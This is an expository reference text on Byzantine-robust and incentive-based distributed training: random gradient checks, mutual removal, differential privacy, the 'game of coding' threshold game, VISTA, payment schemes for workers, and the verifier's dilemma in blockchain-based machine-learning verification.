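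Robust rules usually discount an unusual worker's report, even though the worker may be honest. Krum would never pick the children's hospital's report, and the median would ignore how far it was from the others. The proof counts the lost information as an error caused by differing data and assumes that the hospital will keep sending accurate gradients instead of altering them to steer the model.

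### Random checks and mutual removal

If every worker has access to the same data, other workers can repeat a suspicious calculation, so an aggregator doesn't have to guess from the reports alone. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) uses this to train a model among volunteers without a trusted aggregator. Each worker combines one slice of everybody's gradients using clipping, which limits the influence of outlying reports. A public random seed determines which examples a worker must use, so anyone can recompute its gradient.

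Gorbunov and colleagues divide attacks into four types. The last column of the table lists what honest workers have to do for each defence to work.

| Attack | What a Byzantine worker does | Defence | What honest workers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | sends a false gradient and otherwise behaves normally | random checks | recompute another worker's gradient when chosen |
| Aggregation attack | combines its slice wrongly, while accomplices hide this | public check values, backed by random checks | publish correct check values and verify those of others |
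| Reputation attack | falsely accuses someone, or approves an accomplice without checking | a ban for false accusers and a random choice of checkers | recompute the gradient after every accusation |
| Protocol violation | for example, refuses to send data to one worker | mutual removal | leave together with the offender |

In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, workers check one another's gradients at random. Before combining their gradients, workers publish a digital fingerprint of each one, so that nobody can change a gradient later. After the round, they jointly draw unpredictable random numbers to select some workers as validators and an equal number as targets. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing one of its own. If the result doesn't match the fingerprint, the validator accuses the target, and all the other workers repeat the calculation. They ban the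 target if the accusation was right and the validator if it was wrong.

Their convergence proof relies on each undetected deviation having some chance of leading to a ban, so a Byzantine worker can expect to deviate only a limited number of times. That chance depends on honest validators. Suppose that seven of 16 workers attack in every round and there is one validator. The target is an attacker with probability 7/16, and the validator is then honest with probability 9/15, so a check catches an attacker in about 26% of rounds. If six of the nine honest workers approved their targets without checking, the rate would drop to about 9%. Those six would avoid the work of the calculation and go unpunished, since the protocol penalizes only false accusations, not false approvals.

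Mutual removal deals with offences that have only one witness. If worker A sends worker B no data, B can't prove it to the others. The protocol therefore lets B have A removed without proof if B is removed too. An honest worker, following the protocol, uses this only against an offender, and a Byzantine worker that uses it removes itself. Each use therefore removes at least one Byzantine worker and at most one honest worker, so a Byzantine minority can't become a majority this way. For example, if seven of 16 workers are Byzantine, removing one of each kind leaves six of 14, and the Byzantine share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

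An obedient B leaves as soon as A breaks the rules. Suppose instead that B acts in its own interest, earns 3 per round after costs, and expects the job to last another 1,000 rounds. Removing A this way would cost B 3,000, while all the remaining workers would benefit. Unless A's behaviour threatens the whole job, B does better to keep quiet and hope that A also breaks the rules with another worker, who then removes it. If A knows this, it can withhold data from B with little risk. The arithmetic about shares is still correct, but it applies only when a worker uses the rule.

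The rule makes more sense for volunteers who donate spare computing time, the setting Gorbunov and colleagues have in mind, because they lose little by leaving. However, to stop one party from entering many workers under false names (Sybil identities), the paper also requires newcomers to compute gradients correctly for many rounds before their reports count. A volunteer who has done this work has more to lose by leaving.

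In their main experiment, Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier with 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine. The seven behaved normally for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until they were banned. In separate runs, they reversed their gradients, used false labels, sent their gradients from 1,000 steps earlier, or used one of several other attacks. The protocol usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping, one validator was enough for training to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two, or an eighth of the computing power.

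The protocol had little effect on accuracy when nobody attacked. Ordinary training reached 93.5%, and the protocol finished 0.6% worse with strong clipping and 0.1% better with weak clipping. The coordinate-wise median failed to converge even without an attack. In a second experiment, with a language model on 16 machines and seven attackers, some attacks did serious damage, but the model recovered much faster than retraining from scratch would have taken to reach the same point.

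These are hard tests, since the theoretical error bound that Gorbunov and colleagues quote for clipping covers at most 10% Byzantine workers. They also include some validators that in effect did no checking, because Byzantine validators never accused anyone. But the other nine workers always did their checks, so the results don't show how well the protocol would work if some of them stopped.

### Honest workers with something to protect

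The volunteers' data is public, so following the protocol doesn't expose secrets. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026), taking part can put honest participants' privacy at risk. They may be hospitals or banks, and an outside auditor or another participant may try to work out from the published model whether a particular institution took part.

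Xiang and colleagues protect them with differential privacy, which limits how much one participant's data can affect what the server publishes. Let D and D′ be two collections of the honest participants' data that differ only in one participant's entire dataset. For every set S of possible outputs, whatever the Byzantine participants do, the method must satisfy

P(output in S, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given D′) + δ

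The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about that participant. (This ε is unrelated to the error ε above.) Each honest participant shortens its gradient if it exceeds a maximum length, averages it with its earlier ones and sends the result to a trusted server. For every parameter, the server discards the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. It then adds random noise and updates the model.

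The paper keeps the honest-average goal and the condition on differing data from Allouah and colleagues, and proves that privacy adds a further unavoidable error. The squared gradient at the end of training is, in the worst case, at least of the order of

(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · d · G² · log(1/δ) / (ε² · (n − f)²)

where d is the number of parameters. Byzantine participants alone account for (f/n) · G², and the remaining term is the price of privacy.

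Honest participants have a reason to act on their own behalf, but they no longer count as honest in the model if they do. A hospital that added noise to its own gradients because it distrusted the server would count as Byzantine. Its data would then lose the formal protection, because the privacy definition compares only the data of honest participants. Xiang and colleagues justify trusting the server by citing its legal accountability in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. This accountability gives a hospital a good reason to take part but doesn't oblige it to.

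Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two simple image datasets with 1,000 participants, 250 of them Byzantine. Each participant held images from only two of the ten classes. With privacy protection on, discarding the extreme values gave better accuracy than the other robust rules they tried, though stricter privacy reduced accuracy.

The 750 honest participants took part at every level of privacy. If 250 of them left, the privacy term in the formula would grow by a factor of 2.4 for the same ε and δ, because there would be fewer honest participants to average out the noise. Those who stayed would have to accept a less accurate model or weaker privacy, and either would give the remaining hospitals more reason to leave.

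## A strategic adversary facing honest workers who do not adapt

Krum and the median need more than half of the workers to be honest. A project that lets anonymous participants join can't verify this, and a single participant can enter as many workers as they like. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) drops the honest-majority assumption and instead makes one about the adversary's motives. The adversary wants a wrong result, but it also wants the aggregator to accept its work, because only accepted work earns money.

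The name refers to coding theory, which studies how to add redundancy to data so that a receiver can find and correct errors. The simplest method, repetition coding, gives the same calculation to several workers. With an honest majority, the aggregator can correct errors by taking the median. Without one, it can detect that the reports disagree but can't tell which are right. If it then rejects them all, an adversary can stop the project by disagreeing.

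Akbari Nodehi and colleagues consider projects that run on a blockchain, where the aggregator is a smart contract, a program whose code anyone can read. It is far too slow to train a model, so it pays outside workers to do the computing. The workers could prove cryptographically that they computed correctly, but producing a proof can take more computing than the task itself. Most proof systems also require exact arithmetic, while machine learning relies on rounding and random sampling.

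### Two players and a threshold

The game has two players, the aggregator and the adversary. The honest workers affect the game only through their number and the size of their errors.

Let u be the true result of a calculation, for example one entry of a gradient. A round has four steps:

1. The aggregator publishes a threshold η, which must be at least 2.
2. The adversary reads η and chooses a probability distribution for the errors it will add. It knows u exactly and controls all the adversarial workers.
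3. Each honest worker reports u plus a random error of at most Δ in either direction, which may come from rounding or sampling. Each adversarial worker reports u plus an error drawn from the adversary's distribution.
4. The aggregator accepts the reports if the highest and lowest differ by at most ηΔ. It then takes the midpoint between those two as its estimate. Otherwise it discards everything and pays nobody.

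With a threshold below 2, the aggregator would sometimes reject a round in which everyone was honest, because one worker might be Δ too high and another Δ too low. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) applies the same game to results with many entries, such as whole gradients.

Two numbers describe how a round turns out. The acceptance probability, PA, is the chance that the aggregator accepts. The mean squared error, MSE, is the average squared distance between the estimate and u in the rounds it accepts:

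PA = P(highest report − lowest report ≤ ηΔ)

MSE = E[(estimate − u)² | the aggregator accepts]

Both utilities depend only on PA and MSE. The adversary's utility rises with both. The aggregator's utility never falls when PA rises and never rises when MSE rises, so the players' interests conflict over error but not over acceptance.

This is a Stackelberg game with the aggregator as leader. The aggregator works out the adversary's best reply to each η, then publishes the η that leaves the aggregator best off after that reply. If the adversary has several equally good replies, the aggregator assumes the adversary will pick the most harmful one.

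### A worked example

Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, a tutorial with the same main title as the 2024 paper, work through a case with one honest worker. The worker's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so Δ = 1. The utilities are

adversary: log MSE + ¾ · log PA

aggregator: 25 · PA − MSE

The adversary's best reply in this example is to add either z or −z, each half the time, so it only has to choose the number z. Suppose it adds z, and let x be the honest worker's error. The aggregator accepts if x is at least z − η, which has the probability

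PA = (1 + η − z)/2

When the aggregator accepts, the midpoint is off by (x + z)/2. Averaging the square of this over the accepted values of x gives

MSE = [(1 + z)³ − (2z − η)³] / (24 · PA)

These formulas hold for z between η − 1 and η + 1, and the case of −z is the mirror image.

Suppose the aggregator publishes a threshold of 6.75. If the adversary adds 5.75, the aggregator always accepts, the MSE is 8.35 and the adversary's utility is 2.12. If it adds 7, the MSE rises to 14.5, but the aggregator accepts only 37.5% of the time and the adversary's utility falls to 1.94. The adversary's utility is highest, at 2.15, when it adds about 6.14. The aggregator then accepts 80.7% of the time, and the MSE is 10.07.

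The table repeats this calculation for four thresholds. The tutorial gives the acceptance and error for 2 and 6.75, and those for 4 and 8 follow from the same formulas.

| Threshold η | Adversary's z | PA | MSE | Aggregator's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.26 | 0.37 | 2.10 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 3.89 | 0.55 | 4.73 | 9.1 |
| 6.75 | 6.14 | 0.81 | 10.07 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 7.16 | 0.92 | 13.15 | 9.9 |

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues find that the best threshold is 6.75, although a threshold of 2 is enough to avoid rejecting honest workers when no adversary is present. At a threshold of 2, the adversary would rather have 63% of rounds rejected than keep its errors within the honest range. Tolerating more disagreement more than doubles the share of rounds that produce a result.

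The result is not very accurate. An MSE of 10.07 means a typical error of about 3.2, while the honest worker is never off by more than 1. Using the honest report alone would be much more accurate, but the aggregator can't identify it. The aggregator accepts such large errors because its utility gives acceptance a weight of 25. If the weight were 18 or less, a threshold of 2 would give higher utility than 6.75.

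Other utilities can make the game much less productive. In another of the tutorial's examples, the adversary's utility is log MSE + ¼ · log(PA + 0.3), so it loses little when the aggregator rejects. The aggregator's utility is PA − MSE. The best threshold is then 2, and at equilibrium the aggregator accepts nothing. The aggregator can therefore do without an honest majority only if the adversary cares enough about acceptance.

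### When the aggregator does not know the adversary's aims

The aggregator in the example could calculate z because it knew the adversary's utility. In practice it probably wouldn't know that utility, although the adversary can read the aggregator's rule in the public code.

A result in the 2024 paper helps with this. For a given threshold, let c(α) be the largest MSE that the adversary can cause while keeping PA at α or higher. Whatever its utility, the adversary will choose a point on this curve, since otherwise it could cause more error without losing acceptance. The curve depends on the threshold and the honest workers' errors, but not on either player's utility. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues calculated it for a single honest worker with any symmetric, bounded error. To reach some points, the adversary has to mix two values of z.

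An aggregator can use the curve to infer the error in its estimates, which it can't observe, without knowing u or the adversary's utility. For example, if it sets the threshold to 2 and accepts 37% of rounds, the formula for PA gives a z of 2.26, and the formula for MSE then gives 2.10.

The tutorial describes a learning method based on this. The aggregator tries each of a series of thresholds many times, infers the MSE from how often it accepts, and chooses the threshold with the highest estimated utility. A faster version drops a threshold once it is clearly worse than another. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) also counts what the aggregator loses while experimenting, since every threshold it tries applies to real work.

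The learning method in the tutorial assumes a myopic adversary, one that does what is best for it in the current round. A more patient adversary could deliberately disagree whenever the aggregator tried a strict threshold. The aggregator would conclude that strict thresholds don't work and choose a lenient one, which the adversary could then exploit for the rest of the job. The tutorial does not establish whether such manipulation would succeed.

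### Extra identities

An adversary gains nothing by entering more workers in the game of coding, unlike under the median. *Game of Coding* (2024), a second paper from that year, covers this resistance to Sybil identities.

The adversary gains nothing from controlling more than one worker, because the aggregator uses only the highest and lowest reports. Suppose that u is 0, the honest worker reports 0.5, and the adversary's only worker reports 6.14. With a threshold of 6.75, the aggregator accepts and estimates 3.32. If the adversary adds nine workers that also report 6.14, or anything between 0.5 and 6.14, the estimate stays the same. If one of them reports −0.5 instead, the estimate falls to 2.82, which is closer to u. The adversary does best when it supplies one extreme and an honest worker supplies the other.

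The adversary may still have a reason to create identities. Its utility in the game depends on PA and MSE, not on the number of payments, but if a project pays every worker whose report it accepts, ten identities earn ten times as much as one without moving the estimate any further.

The number of honest workers does affect the outcome. The aggregator doesn't know this number, so it chooses its threshold as if there were only one. With ℓ honest workers, all of them have to be close enough to the adversary's report, and the formula becomes

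PA = ((1 + η − z)/2)^ℓ

More honest workers do not always help the aggregator, because they also give it more chances to find a disagreement. In another of the tutorial's examples, the adversary's utility is log MSE + ¼ · log PA and the threshold is 3.75. With one honest worker, PA is 0.214 and MSE is 6.52. With ten, by the same kind of calculation, the adversary reduces z to about 3.1, and MSE falls to about 1.6 and PA to about 0.17. An aggregator that cared mainly about acceptance would be worse off. The tutorial reports that earlier work found one case in which additional honest workers raised the aggregator's utility and another in which they lowered it.

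### Noise that depends on the answer

In the early versions of the game, the adversary had to use the same error distribution for every value of u. Real attackers may be more flexible. For example, an attacker who sees the true gradient could choose an error that points in the opposite direction.

Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, prove that letting the adversary's errors depend on u doesn't change the equilibrium. Averaging the distributions of any such strategy over all the values u can have gives a single distribution that doesn't depend on u and has exactly the same PA and MSE.

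For example, suppose u is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the adversary adds −6.14 when it is positive and 6.14 when it is negative. Replacing this rule with a coin toss changes neither number, because the aggregator accepts or rejects based on the differences between reports, and u cancels out of both those differences and the distance between the estimate and u.

The proof covers any number of workers and results with any number of entries. But it assumes the adversary cares only about PA and MSE, whereas in training the direction of an error matters as well as its size.

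### Many rounds of training

*VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) extends the game from a single calculation to training. In each round t, the aggregator sends the workers a threshold ηₜ and the current parameters xₜ. If all the reported gradients are within ηₜΔ of each other, the aggregator combines them and updates the model. Otherwise the model stays the same. All workers compute the gradient of the same cost function Q, so the analysis doesn't have to handle workers with different data.

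Let g be the true gradient, γ the step size, p the acceptance probability and σ² the MSE. As before, L limits how quickly the gradient changes. If accepted estimates are right on average, then

expected Q(xₜ₊₁) ≤ Q(xₜ) − pγ(1 − Lγ/2) · ‖g‖² + p(Lγ²/2) · σ²

A more lenient threshold raises both p and σ², and whether that helps depends on the length of the gradient. The following figures use the values of PA and MSE from the worked example, with Lγ = 0.5. Early in training, when the gradient has a length of 10, the formula guarantees an average fall in loss of about 58γ with a threshold of 6.75, but only 27γ with a threshold of 2. Later, when the length is 1.5, the loss could rise by 0.67γ with the lenient threshold, while the strict one still guarantees a fall of 0.43γ.

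VISTA therefore starts with a lenient threshold and tightens it. In each round, the aggregator chooses the threshold at which σ² equals c · ‖g‖², for a constant c set in advance, so that the noise shrinks along with the gradient. The threshold can't go below 2. Once it reaches 2, the aggregator reduces the step size after each accepted round, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

The aggregator has to announce the threshold before the workers compute the gradient on which it depends, so in practice VISTA uses a running average of earlier accepted gradients. The convergence proof instead assumes that the aggregator knows the true length of the gradient in every round.

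Under that assumption, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that within T rounds the smallest expected squared gradient is at most of the order of

ln T / √T

They point out that ordinary stochastic gradient descent converges at the same rate. As T grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the expression falls from 0.092 to 0.014. But the full bound also divides by the lowest acceptance probability. If the aggregator accepts 1% of rounds instead of 37% under the adversary's best reply to the strictest threshold, the bound is 37 times as large. If it accepts none, as in the example where it accepted nothing, the bound is useless.

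Akbari Nodehi and colleagues ran four experiments on a computer with one graphics card. The last column shows the weight on log PA in the adversary's utility, where log MSE has a weight of 1.

| Task | Parameters | Workers | Rounds | Runs | Weight on log PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function | 1 | 10, up to 9 adversarial | 2,000 | 500 | 0.1 |
| Artificial function | 3 | 2, one adversarial | 10,000 | 12,000 | 0.03 |
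| Handwritten digits (LeNet) | 23,942 | 2, one adversarial | 5,000 | 16 | 0.0003 |
| Small photographs (ResNet-18) | 11,173,962 | 2, one adversarial | 5,000 | 16 | 0.00001 |

The pattern was the same in all four. With a high fixed threshold, training made fast progress and then levelled off at a large error, while with a low one it started slowly but reached a smaller error. VISTA did better than any fixed threshold. The best choice of c depended on the task. In the one-parameter task, values from 0.1 to 10 worked well, but with 0.01 the threshold dropped to 2 almost at once and progress was very slow. With ResNet-18, larger values such as 5 and 15 improved the results because the threshold stayed lenient for longer.

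These experiments support tightening the threshold, but they are a weak test of training among hostile strangers. Only two workers trained each neural network, because nobody has yet solved the gradient version of the game for more than two. The adversary was a program that played the calculated best reply, and the honest worker's noise was artificial.

The weights on acceptance also fit poorly with the idea that the adversary wants to be paid. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the adversary would gain more from a 1% rise in MSE than it would lose if its chance of acceptance fell from certainty to one in a million. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues set the weight for each task to keep a trade-off between acceptance and error, not to estimate how much a real attacker wants to be paid.

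### Errors that point the same way

The convergence result depends heavily on the assumption that accepted estimates are right on average. In the earlier proof for robust aggregation, the squared error was multiplied by γ/2, and the error remained no matter how long training ran. In the VISTA inequality, the squared error is multiplied by Lγ²/2, so its effect shrinks as the steps get smaller. This happens because errors that are equally likely to point either way cancel out over many rounds.

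Akbari Nodehi and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that the adversary has a short horizon. Earlier work on the game found that a myopic adversary uses symmetric noise, adding z as often as −z. They say an adversary with a persistent bias would be planning over many rounds, and they leave that case for future work.

But if the aggregator always uses the midpoint, a persistent bias doesn't reduce the adversary's utility, even in the current round. Suppose the threshold is 2, the model has one parameter and the true gradient is 1. Instead of tossing a coin, the adversary adds −2.26 every time. By symmetry, PA is still 0.37 and MSE is still 2.10, so the adversary's utility is the same. The aggregator now accepts only when the honest worker's error is between −1 and −0.26, which averages −0.63. The accepted midpoint is therefore too low by an average of (0.63 + 2.26)/2, or about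 1.45, so the average accepted estimate is −0.45. The model moves in the wrong direction, and smaller steps don't correct this.

A myopic adversary is indifferent between the coin toss and the constant bias, so any interest in the final model would make it choose the bias. In the 2024 paper, the adversary had a reason to be unpredictable, because the aggregator used the best possible estimator for the adversary's distribution and could have subtracted a constant error. An aggregator that always takes the midpoint doesn't make that correction. The convergence guarantee therefore covers an adversary that wants large errors but doesn't care about their direction.

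### What the honest worker has to do

The game needs far fewer honest workers than the median does, but it depends more heavily on the ones it has. At least one worker must be honest, because if the adversary controls all of them, they can send identical reports and the aggregator will accept any error.

The honest worker's errors must also stay within a known limit. Suppose the worker in the example saves money by using a quarter as many data examples, so its errors range from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. If the threshold is 6.75 and the adversary does not change its behavior, PA falls from 0.81 to 0.65 and MSE rises from 10.1 to 11.8. If the threshold is 2, two such workers would differ by more than the threshold in a quarter of rounds, even without an adversary.

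Finally, the adversary must not see the honest worker's error before it reports. If it did, it would place its own report 6.75 away from the honest one, on the side that makes the estimate worse. The aggregator would then accept every round, with an MSE of 15.1. An aggregator that knew about the leak could set the threshold to 2 and accept every round with an MSE of 2.33. This aggregator would do better than in the original equilibrium, so a leak doesn't always do harm, but 6.75 is no longer the right threshold.

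A project can stop the adversary from reading other workers' reports before choosing its own by having workers publish hashes of their results before sending the results themselves, as in the volunteer protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues. That wouldn't stop an honest worker from telling the adversary its result in advance.

### Why payment would move only the adversary

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a rational adversary. Many decentralized systems pay for accepted work, and some also charge a penalty for rejected work. An adversary can influence the result only if the aggregator accepts its work. In the 2024 paper they add the example of an oracle, a service that supplies a blockchain with outside information such as market prices. Someone who distorts a price slightly can profit by trading on it, but only while the oracle keeps running.

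This is plausible for an attacker who earns money from the project or from its results. It doesn't fit the outsider in Ford and Böhme's argument, who has bet that the token's price will fall and gains when training stops. It also doesn't fit a broken machine. If a damaged memory cell made a single worker report −33.8 in every round, the aggregator would reject every round, however many honest workers there were, whereas the median would ignore the faulty report. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues say they concentrate on malicious workers because these are the most important source of aberrant behaviour in decentralized systems.

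Payment should also affect the honest workers, because in VISTA the aggregator pays honest and adversarial workers alike when it accepts a round. If each payment is 1, the honest worker in the example earns an average of 0.81 per round with a threshold of 6.75. If the worker told the adversary its result in advance, the aggregator would accept every round and the worker would earn 1, or 24% more. With a threshold of 2, its earnings would rise from 0.37 to 1. The adversary wouldn't have to offer a bribe, since the aggregator pays both of them more often when their reports agree.

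The honest worker could go further and send whatever number the adversary suggests, which would also save it the computation. The aggregator would then have no honest workers left, and no threshold would limit the error. The game excludes this by giving the honest worker only one strategy. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues argue that an adversary will moderate its behaviour to be paid, but they don't explain why an honest worker would ignore the same payment.

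## Workers who bear the cost of computing

The honest worker in the game of coding computes a gradient in every round, whether or not its pay covers the electricity. *Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain* (Witt, Zafar and colleagues, 2021) lists "the assumption of altruistic worker participation" among the obstacles that keep federated learning within small groups that already trust each other.

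Dropping this assumption requires two quantities, the cost c that a worker bears whenever it computes and the reward R that it earns whenever the aggregator accepts its report. The worked cases below on agreement, participation and inspection are original to this reference.

### Paying workers who agree

Suppose two workers report to an aggregator that pays each of them R if their reports differ by at most 6.75, and otherwise pays neither. The true value is equally likely to be anywhere between −100 and 100, and a worker who computes it is off by at most 1.

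As in the earlier example of two workers paid for matching reports, both sending zero without computing is an equilibrium, and both prefer it because each nets R instead of R − c. If one worker started computing alone, its report would fall within 6.75 of zero only 6.75% of the time (13.5/200), so it would bear the cost c in every round and collect the reward about once in 15.

If one of the two is replaced with a worker who always obeys the protocol, a report of zero passes only if the obedient worker's report is close to zero, which again happens 6.75% of the time. The other worker nets R − c by computing and 0.0675R by sending zero, so computing is more profitable if c is below about 0.93R. The same payment rule now works because the obedient worker's reports tie the reward to the true value.

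One obedient worker may not be enough in a larger group. Suppose two self-interested workers join the obedient one, and all three reports have to agree. If one of the two sends zero, the aggregator rejects about 93% of rounds whatever the other does, so the other has no reason to spend c on computing. Both sending zero is therefore still an equilibrium, although each now earns only 0.0675R on average. The aggregator could fix this by paying each worker for agreeing with the obedient one, but it would have to know which worker is obedient.

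Zero also becomes a better guess as training goes on, because gradients shrink. If the true value lies between −10 and 10, a zero passes 67.5% of the time, and a worker gains by computing only if c is below 0.325R. Tightening the threshold to 2, as VISTA eventually does, cuts the pass rate to 20%. But once the gradient is no larger than the noise, a zero passes at every threshold the game allows.

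*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) removes the reward for skipping training together by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. In one version, each client reports only whether each parameter should go up or down. Two clients earn a point if they agree about the same parameter, and lose a point if one client's report on a second parameter matches the other's report on a third. Suppose both directions are equally common and a client who trains is right 80% of the time. Two such clients agree about the same parameter 68% of the time and match on different ones 50% of the time, so they earn 0.18 points on average. Two clients who always report "up" earn nothing, because they gain a point and lose a point every time.

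Clients who idle together now earn zero on average, but idling together is still an equilibrium, because by the same formula a client who trains while its partner always reports "up" also earns zero on average and has to spend computation on training. Witt and colleagues prove that honest effort earns the most as long as fewer than half of the clients deviate. Their scheme therefore relies on an honest majority instead of test data or knowledge of the right answers.

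### Staying or leaving

A worker who can't profit from faking can still leave. If the aggregator accepts an honest report with probability p, the worker earns pR − c on average, so it stays only if

R > c/p

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition for a server that tests each update on a small private dataset and pays for those that pass. The paper sets the reward at 10 and the cost at 2, so an honest client gains by taking part if its updates pass more than 20% of the time.

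The condition is harder to meet in the game of coding, where an adversary causes some rounds to fail. In the previous section's example, the aggregator accepted 37% of rounds with a threshold of 2 and 80.7% with a threshold of 6.75. If c is 0.5R, the honest worker loses 0.13R per round at the threshold of 2 and leaves, but earns about 0.31R at the threshold of 6.75 and stays. If it was the only honest worker, the adversary can then cause any error it likes once it leaves, so the threshold that looked more accurate ruins the model.

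Against the same adversary, this worker breaks even at a threshold of about 3.4, where the MSE is 3.9 instead of 2.1. An aggregator that gradually tightened the threshold to 2 during training would lose the worker before reaching 2, unless it raised the reward to at least 2.7c. Workers also have to believe that they will be paid. In *SettleFL*, where the aggregator may try to withhold rewards, participants tolerate at most one missing payment before they leave.

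Commey and colleagues tested their scheme with 100 clients, half of whom trained on false labels. The model recognized 96.7% of handwritten digits, compared with 43.5% under plain averaging. Honest clients' average earnings approached 8 per round, the reward minus the cost.

A client in this game can only choose between an honest update and a poisoned one, and both cost 2. It cannot skip the training, although it might well pass the server's test if it did. The server accepts any update with a loss below 2.5. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a model that gives each of the ten digits the same probability has a loss of about 2.3. Once the server's model is at least that good, a client could send it back unchanged and earn 10 instead of 8.

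### Random inspection

An aggregator can also recompute some of the reports at random. In the earlier example of such checks, a worker caught faking only lost the reward. Suppose the worker also pays a penalty S, and the aggregator inspects each report with probability q. Faking then earns (1 − q)R − qS on average, so computing is at least as good if

q ≥ c/(R + S)

With R = 10, c = 6 and S = 20, the aggregator has to inspect one report in five, compared with three in five without the penalty. A higher penalty allows fewer inspections, but an anonymous worker could disappear instead of paying, so the worker has to deposit S in advance. The size of the deposit that workers can afford therefore limits how far the aggregator can cut inspections.

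If recomputing a report costs 6, recomputing one report in five adds an average of 1.2 to the cost of each report. An aggregator with its own hardware can do this work itself. A smart contract can't, so it needs a paid inspector, who also bears the cost of computing and may prefer to skip the work.

### The verifier's dilemma

Suppose inspection deters faking so well that every report is genuine. An inspector who approves every report without looking then gives the same answers as one who recomputes them, and avoids the computation. But if inspectors stop looking at reports, workers again have an incentive to fake them. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, credit this problem, called the verifier's dilemma, to a 2015 paper by Luu and colleagues.

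*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about provers, who train, and verifiers, who check. If checking costs something, honest work always passes, and verifiers report only "Success" or "Fail", then no payment rule has a pure equilibrium in which the prover and the verifiers are all honest. When the prover is honest, a verifier who checks must report "Success". A verifier who doesn't check can send the same report and save the cost of checking, and any payment rule based on the reports pays both the same.

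A bounty for catching fakes makes checking worthwhile only if the verifier expects enough fakes. If checking one stage of training costs 1, and catching a fake pays 50 more than approving the work, a verifier who expects fewer than 2% of jobs to be fake does best not to check. A larger bounty lowers this threshold but can't bring it to zero.

*opML* (2024) describes a system in which a submitter posts the result of a machine-learning computation on a blockchain, and the result stands unless a validator challenges it. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the game with one validator. Either player loses 1 by doing the computation. The validator gains 9 from a successful challenge and loses 1 if a fake goes undetected. The submitter gains 4 from an undetected fake and loses 16 if caught. Each cell lists the validator's payoff first.

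| | Submitter fakes | Submitter computes |
|---|---|---|
| Validator checks | 8, −16 | −1, −1 |
| Validator does not check | −1, 4 | 0, −1 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because in each one, a player would rather switch. In the mixed equilibrium, the submitter fakes 10% of the time and the validator checks 25% of the time, so 7.5% of results are undetected fakes.

Raising the submitter's penalty increases the number of undetected fakes. If the submitter loses 36 instead of 16 when caught, the validator needs to check only 12.5% of the time to keep the submitter indifferent between faking and honest work. The submitter still fakes 10% of the time, because the validator's payoffs haven't changed and that rate keeps the validator indifferent about checking. Undetected fakes therefore rise to 8.75% of submissions. Penalizing the validator 11 for missing a fake, instead of 1, would halve the faking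 rate to 5%.

A higher penalty did help under random inspection, because the aggregator had committed to checking one report in five even if it never found a fake. A validator who decides each time whether to check has made no such commitment.

Researchers have responded by giving verifiers something to find even when nobody cheats. In the training scheme of Zhao and colleagues, some stages contain harmless deviations called flags, and any verifier who reports one earns a reward. If one stage in ten contains a flag worth 15, and checking a stage costs 1, each check earns an average of 1.5 in flag rewards. The theorem no longer applies, because a verifier can't tell where the flags are without checking.

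The attention challenge in *opML* requires randomly selected validators to show that they know the result. The submitter first publishes a hash that conceals the result. Each validator then hashes the result together with its own address, and must respond if this second hash falls below a set value. Only someone who knows the result can tell whether a validator must respond, and a validator who fails to respond when required pays a penalty. Checking is worthwhile for a validator if the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to respond exceeds the cost of computing. *opML* puts the cost of this challenge at $0.002 for a GPT-3.5 request that costs $0.001 to compute. But a validator could get the result from another validator or from the submitter, and respond without computing the result itself.

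*It Takes Two* combines flags with payments based on how verifiers' reports compare, for cases where no one can be certain which reports are right. Its main guarantees hold for each verifier if all the others act honestly, so they establish that honest checking is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

### Two providers and a referee

Another approach is to have two parties do the whole job and investigate only if their results differ. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, apply it to training and other machine-learning tasks. A client gives the same task to two or more computing providers. A referee, who may be the client, settles disputes without being able to train the model itself. With two providers, the procedure is as follows:

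1. Both providers train the model and send the referee a hash of the final result. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each provider sends hashes of the checkpoints it saved during training. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which they disagree.
3. The providers rerun the stretch of training just before that checkpoint and save more frequent checkpoints. They repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step.
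4. Each provider sends hashes for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
5. If the providers disagree about which operation to perform or what its inputs are, the referee can settle the matter from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee performs that one operation itself.

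At least one provider must have got the disputed operation wrong, and the referee can prove which. By the paper's estimate, the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the calculated share of training that a provider has to rerun is under 6%. Storing those checkpoints takes a few hundred gigabytes for a model with eight billion parameters.

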